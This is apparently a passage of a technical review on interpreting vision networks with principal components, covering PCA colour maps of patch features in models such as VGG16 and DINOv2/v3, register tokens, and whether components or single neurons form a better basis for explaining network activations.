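The question is easier to test in AlexNet itself, because a researcher can run the 52 controlled images through the network and plot their coordinates along the disputed component. If the component represents shape, stubby faces should lie near stubby tools and far from spiky faces, but if it represents category, all the faces should lie together whatever their outline.

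## Colour maps of patch features made with PCA, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can also plot a patch's coordinates along the components at the patch's position in the picture. They now often publish maps in which each patch's first three coordinates set its amounts of red, green and blue. Patches with similar colours have similar coordinates, so a reader can see which parts of a picture have similar activations before anyone has named the components.

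### From activation vectors to colours

Bakken, Kvam and colleagues described an early version of these maps for image classifiers in *Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They passed six photographs of dogs and cats through VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and recorded the output of its last convolutional layer. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, this layer has 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid. They used every grid position because the map covers the whole image, whereas Dey and colleagues had kept one random position per image. The six images therefore give 6 × 196 = 1,176 activation vectors, which become the rows of the activation matrix.

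Bakken and colleagues then applied PCA in the usual way. They subtracted the mean to get X and computed the singular value decomposition X = UDVᵀ, where the first three columns of UD hold each position's coordinates along PC1, PC2 and PC3. They put each column back on the 14 × 14 grids, enlarged the grids to the size of the images by interpolation, and used one column for red, one for green and one for blue.

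They also weighted the colours by activity in earlier layers. For each of these layers they summed the channels at every position, enlarged the sums to image size and added the layers together. Multiplying the colours by this total weakened them in the background, where there was less activity. Each cell of a 14 × 14 grid covers 16 × 16 pixels, so finer outlines in the finished map must come from the early layers, which respond to edges, and aren't evidence about the components. The colours depend on training, since the same procedure gave a completely different picture for a VGG16 with random weights.

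*TorchPRISM* (Szandała, 2021) released software for a nearly identical method called Principal Image Sections Mapping (PRISM). The last step of PRISM clips each value to between −1 and 1, then rescales it to between 0 and 1. A patch with the values (0.6, −1, 0) becomes 80% red, 0% green and 50% blue, and a patch at the mean becomes mid-grey. Since the sign of a component is arbitrary, another run could make the first patch 20% red instead of 80%. The hue of a patch therefore has meaning only in comparison with other patches in the same map.

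### Why colours hold only within one batch

Each batch of images has its own mean and components, so red in one map and red in another can stand for unrelated directions. In the batch of six photographs, the colours separated dogs, cats and background. When Bakken and colleagues ran the method on one photograph at a time, the colours marked details such as ears and noses. The network was the same, but a single photograph of a dog contains no variance between dogs and cats. To compare a new image with an existing map, a researcher has to reuse the old mean, components and colour scale.

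Bakken and colleagues used this dependence to look more closely at similar classes. They first mapped one image from each of the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs. The animals had similar colours and the vehicles had others, while chairs, sofas, potted plants and dining tables had only weakly distinctive colours. Three components gave only a rough indication for such varied images. A second batch, with four images each of cats, dogs, cows, horses and sheep, separated the cats and dogs from the farm animals, which still looked alike.

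They used these maps to predict which classes a classifier built on VGG16's features would confuse, then retrained the final layer to check. As expected, the classifier mistook 11% of sheep and 8.9% of horses for cows, and recognised only 54% of dining tables. The maps gave a useful first guess, but they did not rank the errors. The classifier mistook 5.5% of dogs for cats, about as often as it mistook cows for horses (5.4%), although the maps had suggested little confusion between cats and dogs. It also recognised 82% of potted plants, the same share as for horses, although the plants' colours in the maps were weak.

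### Separating the object before colouring its parts

Colour maps became more detailed with vision transformers, because a transformer keeps one activation vector per patch through all its layers, while a convolutional network's grid shrinks with depth. In *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, Amir and colleagues (2021) mapped two transformers with the same architecture. One was trained to classify labelled images, and the other was trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, which uses images without labels. The researchers ran PCA on the patches of 18 animal photographs, showed PC1 by itself and used PC2 to PC4 as the three colour channels.

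In deep layers, PC1 mostly separated the animal from its background. Amir and colleagues used clustering, not PCA, to find the animal's parts. They clustered the patches, used the model's attention to select the foreground clusters, and clustered the foreground patches again.

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) used PCA first to remove the background and then to colour the remaining patches. They fitted the first PCA to all patches and kept only those with a positive coordinate along PC1. They then fitted a second PCA to the remaining patches of three images from one category and turned its first three components into colours. Corresponding parts had matching colours across changes in pose and style, and even across different kinds of object.

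A small example shows why the second fit helps. Suppose half of the patches show an animal and half show background, and the two halves lie 10 units apart along one axis. Along a second axis, half of the background patches show sky and lie at 3, and the other half show grass and lie at −3. Along a third axis, half of the animal patches show the head and lie at 2, and the other half show legs and lie at −2. All other coordinates are zero.

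| Difference between patches | Variance over all patches | Variance over animal patches |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 25 | 0 |
| Sky and grass | 4.5 | 0 |
| Head and legs | 2 | 4 |

The difference between head and legs is PC3 in the first PCA, with 6% of the variance, and PC1 in the second, with all of the variance. If the background were slightly more varied, the difference would not appear in the first map.

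In the first stage, the sign of the coordinates is arbitrary, so a person has to check which side of zero contains the object. The threshold of zero is the mean of all the patches. If the animal fills 90% of the patches in the example, its patches lie only 1 unit from the threshold and the background patches lie 9 units from it. A little variation among the animal's patches would then put some of them on the wrong side.

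Oquab and colleagues call the matching parts an emergent property, because nobody had trained the model to find parts. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, but Amir and colleagues had already made a related check on 50 images from five animal categories, in which people had marked the body parts. They arranged all the patches on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. Patches from the DINO model grouped mainly by body part, whatever the animal, while those from the model trained with labels grouped mainly by animal. The agreement between parts therefore depends on how a transformer was trained as well as on its architecture.

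### Maps as evidence of quality in DINOv3

Colour maps have since become a way to advertise models. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a self-supervised transformer with about 7 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers per patch. They present PCA maps as evidence that its patch features are sharp, low in noise and consistent in meaning. In a map of an aerial photograph, for example, roads, houses and greenery have distinct colours. Another figure compares DINOv3 with three other models on identical grids of 80 × 60 patches, and DINOv3's map looks the cleanest.

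The colours of the maps in this comparison are partly a matter of taste. Three components have eight combinations of signs and can be assigned to colours in six ways, so every map has 48 versions. Siméoni and colleagues looked at all of them and published the most visually compelling one. This choice can make a boundary more striking, but it cannot create a grouping, because swapping or inverting channels does not change the numerical differences between patches. For some high-resolution maps they also removed the background first, so those maps are not evidence of how well the model separates an object from its surroundings.

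Scores on labelled data are stronger evidence than the maps. The team trained a linear layer to assign every patch to a category such as "wall" or "car", using all 4,096 numbers instead of three. For each category, they divided the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averaged the results over categories. On the ADE20K dataset, DINOv3 scored 55.9, DINOv2 49.5 and SigLIP 2, a model trained on captioned images, 42.7. DINOv3 is best in both the maps and the scores, but only the scores measure the difference.

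DINOv3's clean maps are also partly a direct result of its training. In long training runs, classification kept improving while patches began to resemble unrelated patches elsewhere in the image. Siméoni and colleagues countered this with a method they call Gram anchoring, which adds the penalty

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

where the rows of X_S are the model's activation vectors for the patches of one image, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds those of an earlier version of the model. Each entry of X_S X_Sᵀ, called a Gram matrix, is the similarity of two patches.

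The Gram matrix determines the colour map. For centred data, XXᵀ = UD²Uᵀ, so the Gram matrix's eigenvectors and eigenvalues give the coordinates UD, apart from arbitrary signs and ties. Centring also requires only the Gram matrix. Two networks with the same Gram matrix for an image would therefore produce the same map, even if their individual neurons responded to different things. Training a model to match the similarities of an earlier, smoother version pushes it towards that version's map.

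With the best form of this penalty, the ADE20K score in one test rose from 50.3 to 55.7, so the change was more than visual. ImageNet classification accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%. Patch similarities can thus improve a great deal without the model getting better at recognising whole images.

Better similarities within one image do not guarantee other local properties either. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compares ordinary Gram anchoring with a variant that takes its target from a DINO model. In a medium-sized transformer, the variant made patches much easier to match between views but had mixed effects on how well their appearance could be recovered. In a larger one, it improved the recovery of appearance in deep layers but did not consistently improve matching. A colour map of a single image does not test matching between views or the recovery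 of appearance.

### Very large activations and register tokens

A few patches with extreme feature vectors can determine a principal component. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of patches in DINOv2 had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. Suppose the ordinary vectors have length 1 and point in many directions, while 2% have length 10 and all point the same way. The long vectors then account for about two thirds of the total variance. PC1 aligns with them, and its colour channel shows scattered bright dots on an almost uniform background.

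The dots usually appear in plain background, such as sky, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues tested what the long vectors contain by training linear models on them. These models predicted a patch's position correctly for 22.8% of the long vectors and 41.7% of ordinary ones. Models trained to identify the type of aircraft in a photograph from one randomly chosen patch were right 79.1% of the time with a long vector and 17.1% with an ordinary one. Their explanation is that large transformers reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, so a bright dot in the sky is part of the model's computation but has little to do with the sky itself.

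To fix this, they added a few extra vectors, called register tokens, to the list of patches for the model to use as storage, and discarded them at the output. The long patch vectors disappeared, and maps of the first component became visibly smoother. DINOv2's score on ADE20K rose from 46.6 to 47.9. A method for locating objects without labels improved more, from 35.3% to 55.4% correct on one dataset, but it did slightly worse when registers were added to OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

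One register was enough to remove the dots, but Darcet and colleagues used four, as do DINOv3 and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated transformer design. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows that researchers can add a register to a finished model without retraining it, and suggests that trained registers may mainly hold large activations. Cleaner maps do not always bring better scores. In an early test of the DINOv3 model, registers removed the long vectors, but the ADE20K score fell from 53.2 to 53.0.

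Siméoni and colleagues also found large values that registers did not prevent. A few channels had very high activations in every patch of every image, and these activations grew in deeper layers. Centring removes the constant part of such a channel, but the remaining variation may still be large enough to dominate PCA. Deleting these channels from the trained model barely changed its performance on the tasks tested, so a map dominated by them would show little that is useful for those tasks. Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying the model's final normalization step before using the last layer's output.

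### Position signals and discarded components

A transformer adds position information to each patch, because otherwise it would have no information about where in the image the patch came from. Amir and colleagues found that patches grouped mostly by location in shallow layers and increasingly by content in deeper ones. A map of a shallow layer may therefore change colour smoothly from one side to the other, whatever is in the picture. Middle layers contain information about both location and content. One remedy is to average the activations at each grid position over many varied images and subtract that average before fitting PCA.

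Parts might also share a colour because they lie in similar places in the image, as eyes tend to in close-up portraits. This explanation is less likely for the DINOv2 examples, because matching parts kept their colours when the pose changed.

A map with three colour channels also shows only three of the components. If the variance in a layer with 4,096 dimensions fell off as 1/n, like the spectrum reported for mouse visual cortex, the first three components would explain only 21% of it. Two patches with the same colour could then differ widely along the other 4,093. Stretching each channel to the full range of brightness also makes PC3 look as prominent as PC1, even if it has a tenth of the variance. Printing the explained variance ratios next to the map would show readers how much variance it omits.

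### Grouped patches and used features

A clean map shows that patches from the same object or part have similar coordinates along the directions of greatest variance, but it doesn't establish that the features are good for anything else. Darcet and colleagues also mapped a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Its map had no bright dots, yet a linear classifier trained on its features reached only about 75% on ImageNet, compared with 84.3% for a DINOv2 model of the same size whose patches included the long vectors.

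A coloured region is also not necessarily a reason for the network's answer. Szandała presented PRISM as a way to find the features that "contributed the most for the classification", but the algorithm does not use the class scores. Bakken and colleagues state that their colours have no direct connection to the final classification. Szandała and Maciejewski (2022), in *PRISM*, later gave the example of a photograph of a dog beside a mushroom. The map highlighted both, although the network's leading predictions were all types of dog. Szandała and Maciejewski call the lack of any measure of importance the method's biggest drawback.

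In the same paper, PRISM gave the eyes of a coyote and a timber wolf different colours while most other parts matched, so Szandała and Maciejewski pasted each animal's eyes onto the other. The network still ranked the original animal first, but with much less confidence, and the other animal moved into second place. This supports the idea that the eyes help the network tell the two apart. However, pasting leaves visible seams, which could lower the network's confidence by themselves, and the test covered only one pair of photographs. Swapping the ears or a patch of fur in the same way would show whether the eyes have a larger effect than other regions.

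## Principal components compared with single neurons, 2021 to 2026

Every method described so far replaces a layer's neurons with components before anyone looks at a picture. Researchers disagree about whether this helps. Some argue that a network computes with its individual neurons, so the neuron axes are the natural ones to study. Others argue that a layer spreads most of what it represents over many neurons, so no single neuron shows it.

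### How a nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes

A purely linear layer has no preferred axes. If R is a rotation matrix, rotating the activations x to Rx and replacing the next layer's weights W with WRᵀ leaves that layer's output unchanged, because WRᵀRx = Wx.

ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have weighted sums (2, −1), ReLU turns them into (2, 0). Rotating the sums clockwise by 45 degrees first gives about (0.71, −2.12), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0), and rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (2, 0). Changing the next layer's weights can't correct this in general, because ReLU discards different information with and without the rotation. The neuron axes are therefore "privileged", meaning that the network's computation depends on them in a way that it doesn't depend on other axes.

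Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that representational axes were consistent between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. This suggests the axes are not arbitrary, since arbitrary axes could be unrelated in separately trained networks even when the networks represent the same information.

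Many common comparisons of networks cannot detect whether individual neurons agree. For example, if one network has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance and a second has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees, the distances between images are identical in both, and linear regression predicts either network perfectly from the other. But each neuron's best match in the other network has a correlation of only 0.71. A test for privileged axes therefore has to compare individual neurons across networks.

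Khosla and colleagues also report that the axes brains and networks use have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring downstream. Their results count against the view that neuron axes are arbitrary, but they don't establish that neurons are better than components. Components can also be consistent across networks, because two networks with identical distances between images have identical coordinates along their principal components, apart from flipped signs and ties between components with equal variance.

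In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, with an extra objective that either increased or decreased one layer's alignment with the same layer of a reference network. For every layer, networks trained for high alignment classified images more accurately than those trained for low alignment, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

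The result fits the idea that some axes work better than others, but a loss of useful information could also explain it. The alignment measure depends on both single neurons and the population as a whole, so training a network to differ from a good classifier may push it away from useful information as well as useful axes. A helpful control would align networks with a randomly rotated copy of the reference, which contains the same information along different axes.

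### Rotating a layer to test its neurons

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes privileged, but they can still be hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether these axes are unusually easy to interpret, using the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The score was the number of different visual concepts that matched at least one channel.

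The experiment then rotated the activations with a random orthogonal matrix Q and scored the new axes the same way. Intermediate steps used Qᵅ, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). In two dimensions, for example, if Q turns the axes by 60 degrees, α = 0.5 turns them by 30. The number of concepts that appeared fell as the rotation grew. If interpretability were a property of typical directions, the rotation would have changed which concepts appeared but not how many. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports a significant drop after full rotation of two further AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet.

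These experiments are good evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. A random unit vector in a space of 256 channels typically gives each channel a weight of about 1/16 regardless of how the channels behave, whereas principal components mix channels that vary together. The rotation experiments did not include principal components, so it remained unclear whether components or neurons are easier to interpret.

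### Residual streams and the limits of the argument

The argument from nonlinearity is weaker in a transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers passed from block to block for each patch. Each block reads the stream through a weight matrix and adds its output back, and no ReLU or similar function acts directly on the stream's channels. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the network's output almost unchanged.

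Most vision transformers apply layer normalization before each block, which limits the rotations that keep the output exactly the same. For every patch, layer normalization subtracts the average over all channels and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation must leave this direction in place. Any scaling of individual channels can move into the next weight matrix, so it adds no further limit. ReLU is more restrictive because it singles out every neuron axis.

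Training may still make the channels of a residual stream unequal. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its results can depend on the axes even when the network's architecture does not. A few DINOv3 channels had very high activations in every patch, which also suggests that residual stream channels are not interchangeable in practice.

Other parts of the same networks do have privileged axes. Each transformer block contains a hidden layer that applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately. In a standard residual network such as ResNet-50, a ReLU follows each addition, so the main stream has privileged axes too. The case for studying single neurons therefore depends on the layer, and a case made for a convolutional network may not hold for a transformer.

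### Patterns spread over many neurons

The case for components rests on the observation that neurons rarely fire alone. Dey and colleagues argued in 2020 that studying each neuron's preferred image is therefore insufficient and sometimes misleading.

Suppose 100 neurons all respond weakly to some attribute s, such as the brightness of a scene, and each also responds to things that the others don't. The activation of neuron i is s + eᵢ, where s has variance 1 and the unrelated response eᵢ has variance 4. The correlation between a single neuron and s is only 0.45, so the neuron's preferred images would mostly reflect something else, and a researcher who studied every neuron individually could miss the shared attribute. The first principal component gives all 100 neurons the same weight, so the unrelated responses largely cancel and the component's correlation with s is 0.98.

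Experiments with people also give reason to doubt that single hidden neurons are interpretable, at least in AlexNet. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), people judged whether images optimized to activate individual AlexNet units looked like familiar objects. The rate was highest for the output units, at 71.2%, and few units in the hidden layers were interpretable. Even when an image was recognisable, the unit did not necessarily respond selectively to the object in it. However, the question concerned objects, and a hidden unit that responds to a texture or an edge could be understandable even if its image doesn't look like an object.

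### Forty-two components or 2,782 neurons

Dey and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two bases in their 2025 paper. They used two measurements to judge whether explanations accurately reflect how the network works (completeness) and a user study to judge whether people can understand them (interpretability).

They first measured explained variance by sorting the components and the neurons of each AlexNet layer by variance and counting how many were needed to reach a given share of the total. In fc1, the first fully connected layer, 80% of the variance took 42 components or 2,782 neurons to explain.

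PCA maximises explained variance, so the direction of this result was certain in advance and only the size of the gap is informative. If fc1's neurons were uncorrelated, the components would be the neurons themselves and both counts would be the same. A gap this large means that the neurons are strongly correlated.

The two counts are easier to judge when compared with calculated ones. The layer has 4,096 neurons, so a random direction explains on average 1/4,096 of the variance. We can also calculate how many components would be needed if the variance of the nth component were proportional to 1/n, as in the recordings from mouse visual cortex.

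| Directions in fc1 | Number needed for 80% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Principal components (measured) | 42 |
| Components with a 1/n spectrum (calculated) | About 690 |
| Highest-variance neurons (measured) | 2,782 |
| Random orthogonal directions (calculated) | About 3,277 |

The variance in fc1 is thus much more concentrated than in a 1/n spectrum. Neurons do only slightly better than random directions on this measure, which suggests that most neurons have similar variances.

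A researcher might need to study far fewer than 2,782 neurons to learn what the 42 components reveal, because that figure counts only each neuron's own variance. If all the activations in fc1 lay exactly in a 42-dimensional subspace, almost any 42 neurons would be enough to calculate the other 4,054. Yet if all neurons had the same variance, it would still take 3,277 of them to reach 80% of the total by this count. A fairer comparison would also count the variance that the chosen neurons predict in the others, as in the earlier two-neuron example. Components would still do at least as well, but the gap could be far smaller.

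### Removing components and neurons from AlexNet

Explained variance does not measure how the network uses its activations, so Dey and colleagues also used ablation. They removed components one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and measured AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. They did the same with neurons and repeated both in the opposite order. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons.

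The example with 100 neurons explains why this might happen. If the next layer averages the neurons to read the attribute s, removing one neuron leaves 99% of the signal, while removing the first component eliminates it. This difference between the bases is real, because the network has stored the attribute across many neurons and only the component combines their activations.

But the comparison also removes unequal amounts of activity. Removing 42 components from fc1 takes out 80% of the variance, while the top 42 neurons hold at most about 38%. (The top 2,782 neurons hold 80% of the variance, and the other 1,314 share the remaining 20%, an average of 0.015% each. Every neuron in the top 2,782 must have at least that much, which leaves at most 38% for the first 42.) The true figure is probably much lower. One could instead match the variance by comparing 42 components with 2,782 neurons,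 but that would remove most of the layer's neurons and might well cause a larger drop than removing the components. The right comparison depends on whether a researcher wants to limit the number of directions to study or the amount of activity to account for.

Another reason for caution is that Dey and colleagues sorted neurons by variance, although a neuron's effect also depends on its outgoing weights. A neuron with variance 1 and an outgoing weight of 10 adds a variance of 100 to the next layer's sum, whereas one with variance 9 and a weight of 1 adds 9. Sorting by variance would put the less influential neuron first. Sorting components by variance can cause the same problem, so the fairest comparison would sort both neurons and components by their measured effect on accuracy.

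### Recognising the right order of a row of images

In the user study, Dey and colleagues showed 22 participants two versions of the row of image patches for each component or neuron, one in the correct order and one shuffled. Participants chose the version that appeared to change coherently from left to right, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, they picked the correct order more often for components than for neurons in every layer. The differences were largest in conv2, the second convolutional layer, and in fc1 and fc2, the first two fully connected layers.

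This is better evidence than the labels in the 2020 study because each question had a correct answer that didn't depend on what the researchers expected. However, the questions only tested whether people could see an order, not whether they could say what was changing. Patches that gradually darken would be easy to put in order even if the component did not represent brightness alone.

Choosing patches by their distance from a target point may also have favoured components. If the total variance in fc1 is scaled to 100, an average neuron has a variance of 0.024 and an average component among the first 42 has a variance of 1.9. A point five standard deviations from the mean is then at a squared distance from it of about 0.6 along the neuron's axis and about 48 along the component, while a typical patch is at a squared distance of 100. Moving the target along the neuron's axis therefore changes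 its squared distance from a typical patch by only about 1%, so the same few patches may be nearest at every point. In that case, nobody could put the row of patches in order, even if the neuron had a clear meaning.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also large in conv2, which has far fewer channels, each holding a larger share of the variance. Still, the study would be worth repeating with patches sorted by the neuron's own activation, which is how researchers usually display neurons.

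Variance may make a direction easier to recognise for other reasons too. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) ranked the channels of a deep network by variance. People identified the features of higher-variance channels faster, with a correlation of 0.37 between a channel's rank and the reaction time. According to the paper, this suggests that high-variance features are more salient to people. If so, a fair user study should compare components and neurons with similar shares of the variance, because otherwise any difference between them may only reflect the effect of variance.

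Automated scores could extend such comparisons beyond what 22 people can look at. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* proposes an interpretability index that applies equally to neurons and principal components. The index is the average similarity between every pair of the M images that activate a direction most. A fair comparison would have to score both ends of each component, because both are meaningful, whereas a ReLU neuron has only one meaningful end.

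Dey and colleagues made all three measurements on AlexNet only, not on the other networks in their online viewer, so they limit their advice against using neurons to "networks like AlexNet". Some of the biggest differences appeared in AlexNet's large fully connected layers, which most later designs lack.

### The order in which components develop

Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, asked whether principal components or single neurons better reveal how features develop during training. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and computed the principal components of each finished network's activations. They projected the activations from every earlier epoch (one pass through the training images) onto these components.

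The high-variance components were almost fully developed after one epoch. Lower-variance components settled gradually, some only in the final epochs. Individual neurons did not divide clearly into early and late developers. The pattern for components persisted when Chen and Bonner added spatial constraints that made neurons with similar functions cluster together. They conclude that components, not neurons, are the natural basis for understanding visual features.

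A linear unit trained with squared error on centred inputs illustrates a plausible mechanism for such an order. Along an eigenvector of the input covariance with eigenvalue λ, each training step multiplies the error in the unit's weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If the inputs are the two neurons from the earlier example, with eigenvalues 7 and 1, and η = 0.1, the error remaining after five steps is 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2% along PC1 and 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% along PC2. The unit therefore learns to use high-variance directions first. A deep network is not linear and the inputs to each layer change as it trains, so this calculation only makes the finding less surprising.

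Choosing the components from the finished network could also produce part of the order by itself. Suppose the activations at epoch 1 differ from the final ones by random amounts, with variance 1 in every direction, so that no direction is really learned before another. Measure development by the correlation between early and final coordinates. For a component with final variance λ, this correlation is

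√(λ / (λ + 1)).

A component with variance 100 has a correlation of 0.995 and appears finished, while one with variance 0.1 has a correlation of 0.30 and appears to have barely started.

The same assumption explains why neurons might show no order. If two neurons each combine those two components equally, each has a final variance of about 50, and their correlation is 0.99. They look equally developed because each is a mixture, not because of how the network learns.

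Two checks would help separate real learning from this effect. Researchers could compare the early and final activations in absolute terms, because the remaining difference in the example above is the same in every direction. They could also find the components at epoch 1 and track them through training. If the high-variance directions of the young network remained important at the end, choosing them with hindsight could not explain that result.

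Networks do not always learn in order of variance. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) describes networks trained to compress and rebuild configurations from the Ising model, a grid of two-valued spins that physicists use to study magnets. The paper projects the reconstruction error onto the first 13 principal components of the training data. The networks learned these components mostly at the same time, not from the highest variance down.

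These components came from the data, so they stayed the same throughout training and didn't depend on the finished network. This avoids the problem of hindsight, but it also means the study tested something slightly different from the components of a hidden layer. Ising configurations are also unlike photographs. The paper suggests that the network learned patterns of different sizes in a similar way, which might explain why the components developed together.

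### Dimensions shared across networks and brains

A basis would also be more useful if its directions reappeared in other networks, because an explanation worked out for one network would then apply to many. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024; journal version 2025) measured how often principal components reappear in other networks.

They compared three sets of trained networks: 20 copies of ResNet-18 with different random starting weights, 19 classifiers with different architectures, and 9 copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks. For each layer, they took the maximum of every channel over all positions and ran PCA on the results for 72,128 photographs. This gave nearly 230,000 components. They then used a separate set of 872 photographs to measure how well other networks could predict each component.

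For each component, they used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict its coordinates from the activations of another network. They then computed the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out images. The component's universality score is the median correlation across all the other networks. A score near 1 means the other networks contain the same information, and a score near 0 means the component is peculiar to its own network.

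They scored similarity to the human brain in the same way, using scans of eight people who had looked at the 872 photographs. Most components scored near zero on both measures. A small minority scored highly on both, and almost none resembled the brain without also being shared across networks. The pattern was similar in early and late layers and hardly depended on whether the networks differed in starting weights, architecture or task.

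Natural images alone could make some components similar across networks, even without training. Chen and Bonner tested this on 20 untrained networks with random weights. These networks also shared some components, but those components resembled the brain much less than the ones shared by trained networks, and mainly reflected simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness. Training therefore contributes something beyond the statistics of the images.

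A few shared components were enough to account for a standard measure of similarity between networks and brains. To compute it, researchers measure how far apart each pair of images is in the network's responses and in the brain's, then correlate the two sets of distances. When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its ten or even five most universal components, the correlation stayed about the same or rose slightly.

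Components with more variance usually had higher universality scores, but some of a layer's first ten components scored as low as others ranked far lower by variance. A researcher who studies only the leading components of one network will therefore include some that other networks lack.

Later work supports the link between shared dimensions and biological vision. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74 across models) and human judgements about images (0.76). These correlations alone do not separate the effect of universality from the effects of other qualities that good models share.

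These results do not settle whether components or neurons are the better basis, because linear regression gives almost the same result whichever axes describe the predicting network. Regression can show that two networks contain the same dimension, but not that both represent it along a single axis. Chen and Bonner chose components mainly to count distinct dimensions without counting redundant neurons several times. They leave open whether sparse or non-orthogonal directions would be even more widely shared.

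The findings of Chen and Bonner are compatible with those of Khosla and colleagues. If two networks share a ten-dimensional subspace, and each has ten neurons within it that respond to the same ten things, regression will detect the shared subspace and a neuron-by-neuron comparison will detect the shared axes. To test whether single neurons or single components agree more closely across networks, a study would have to match neurons with neurons and components with components in the same networks.

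## Whether a network relies on its high-variance directions

The two-neuron layer from the start of this account shows how far variance and use can diverge. Its covariance matrix, [[4, 3], [3, 4]], puts 87.5% of the variance along PC1, the sum of the neurons, and 12.5% along PC2, their difference. Suppose the next layer computes only

y = a₁ − a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. The activation vector (8, 3) gives y = 5. Removing PC1, by setting its coordinate to the mean, changes the vector to (6, 1) and leaves y at 5. Removing PC2 changes it to (7, 4), so y falls to 3, and every other image would then give 3 as well. The output depends entirely on the smaller component.

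For any linear readout y = wᵀa, the variance of the output is a sum with one term per component:

wᵀCw = Σᵢ λᵢ(w · vᵢ)².

Each component contributes to the output's variance its own variance times the square of the weight that the next layer gives it. In the example, PC1 contributes 7 × 0 and PC2 contributes 1 × 2. If w pointed in a random direction, the squared weights would be equal on average, so the average contributions would be proportional to the variances. Variance is therefore a sensible guess at how much the network uses a component when a researcher knows nothing about the later layers. But training sets the weights of those layers, which can amplify a low-variance component or suppress a high-variance one.

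### Nearly full accuracy with 25 directions

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) tested how many directions a classifier needs. They trained two copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and compared the same layer in both. Their method first applies singular value decomposition to each layer's activations and keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. It then uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to find pairs of directions, one from each network, along which the activations correlate most strongly across images, in order of decreasing correlation.

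The team then projected the layer's activations onto the first few of these directions and ran the rest of the network without retraining it. In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. The team needed far more than 25 individual neurons to match that accuracy, whether it picked them at random or by highest activation.

The network can thus do without most directions in the layer, but this doesn't show that it relies on the ones with the most variance. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so variance matters only for the 99% cutoff. If a second network reproduced the difference between the two neurons in the example more faithfully than their sum, CCA would rank PC2 first. The comparison was with neurons, so it also doesn't show whether the first 25 principal components would have worked as well.

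A network's reliance on a small number of directions is partly unavoidable near the output. A classifier with ten classes computes ten scores as weighted sums of the activations in its last hidden layer, so at most ten directions in that layer can affect the scores, however many neurons it has. Earlier layers don't have this limit, because the weighted sums of their activations pass through a nonlinear function before reaching the output.

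Raghu and colleagues describe many low-variance directions as primarily noise, so they discard the last 1% of the variance. In the two-neuron example, discarding the smaller component would remove the only one that matters. Discarding 1% of the variance is safer than discarding 12.5%, but it still assumes that later layers don't amplify the discarded directions.

### More components than intrinsic dimensions

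The number of components can also overstate how many things vary in a layer. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, the smallest number of coordinates that describes them without significant loss. These coordinates may follow a curved surface, but PCA fits only flat ones, so it can need more components to describe the same activations.

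Their estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a small radius r grows as rᵈ, so in high dimensions the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ has the probability density

f(μ) = dμ^−(d+1),

and the maximum-likelihood estimate from N images is d = N / Σ ln μᵢ. If the second neighbour is typically 2.7 times as far away as the first, the estimate is 1. If it is typically only 6% farther away, the estimate is about 17.

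In the last hidden layer of VGG16, TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18, but explaining 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components. Across layers and networks, the number of components was ten to a hundred times the TwoNN estimate.

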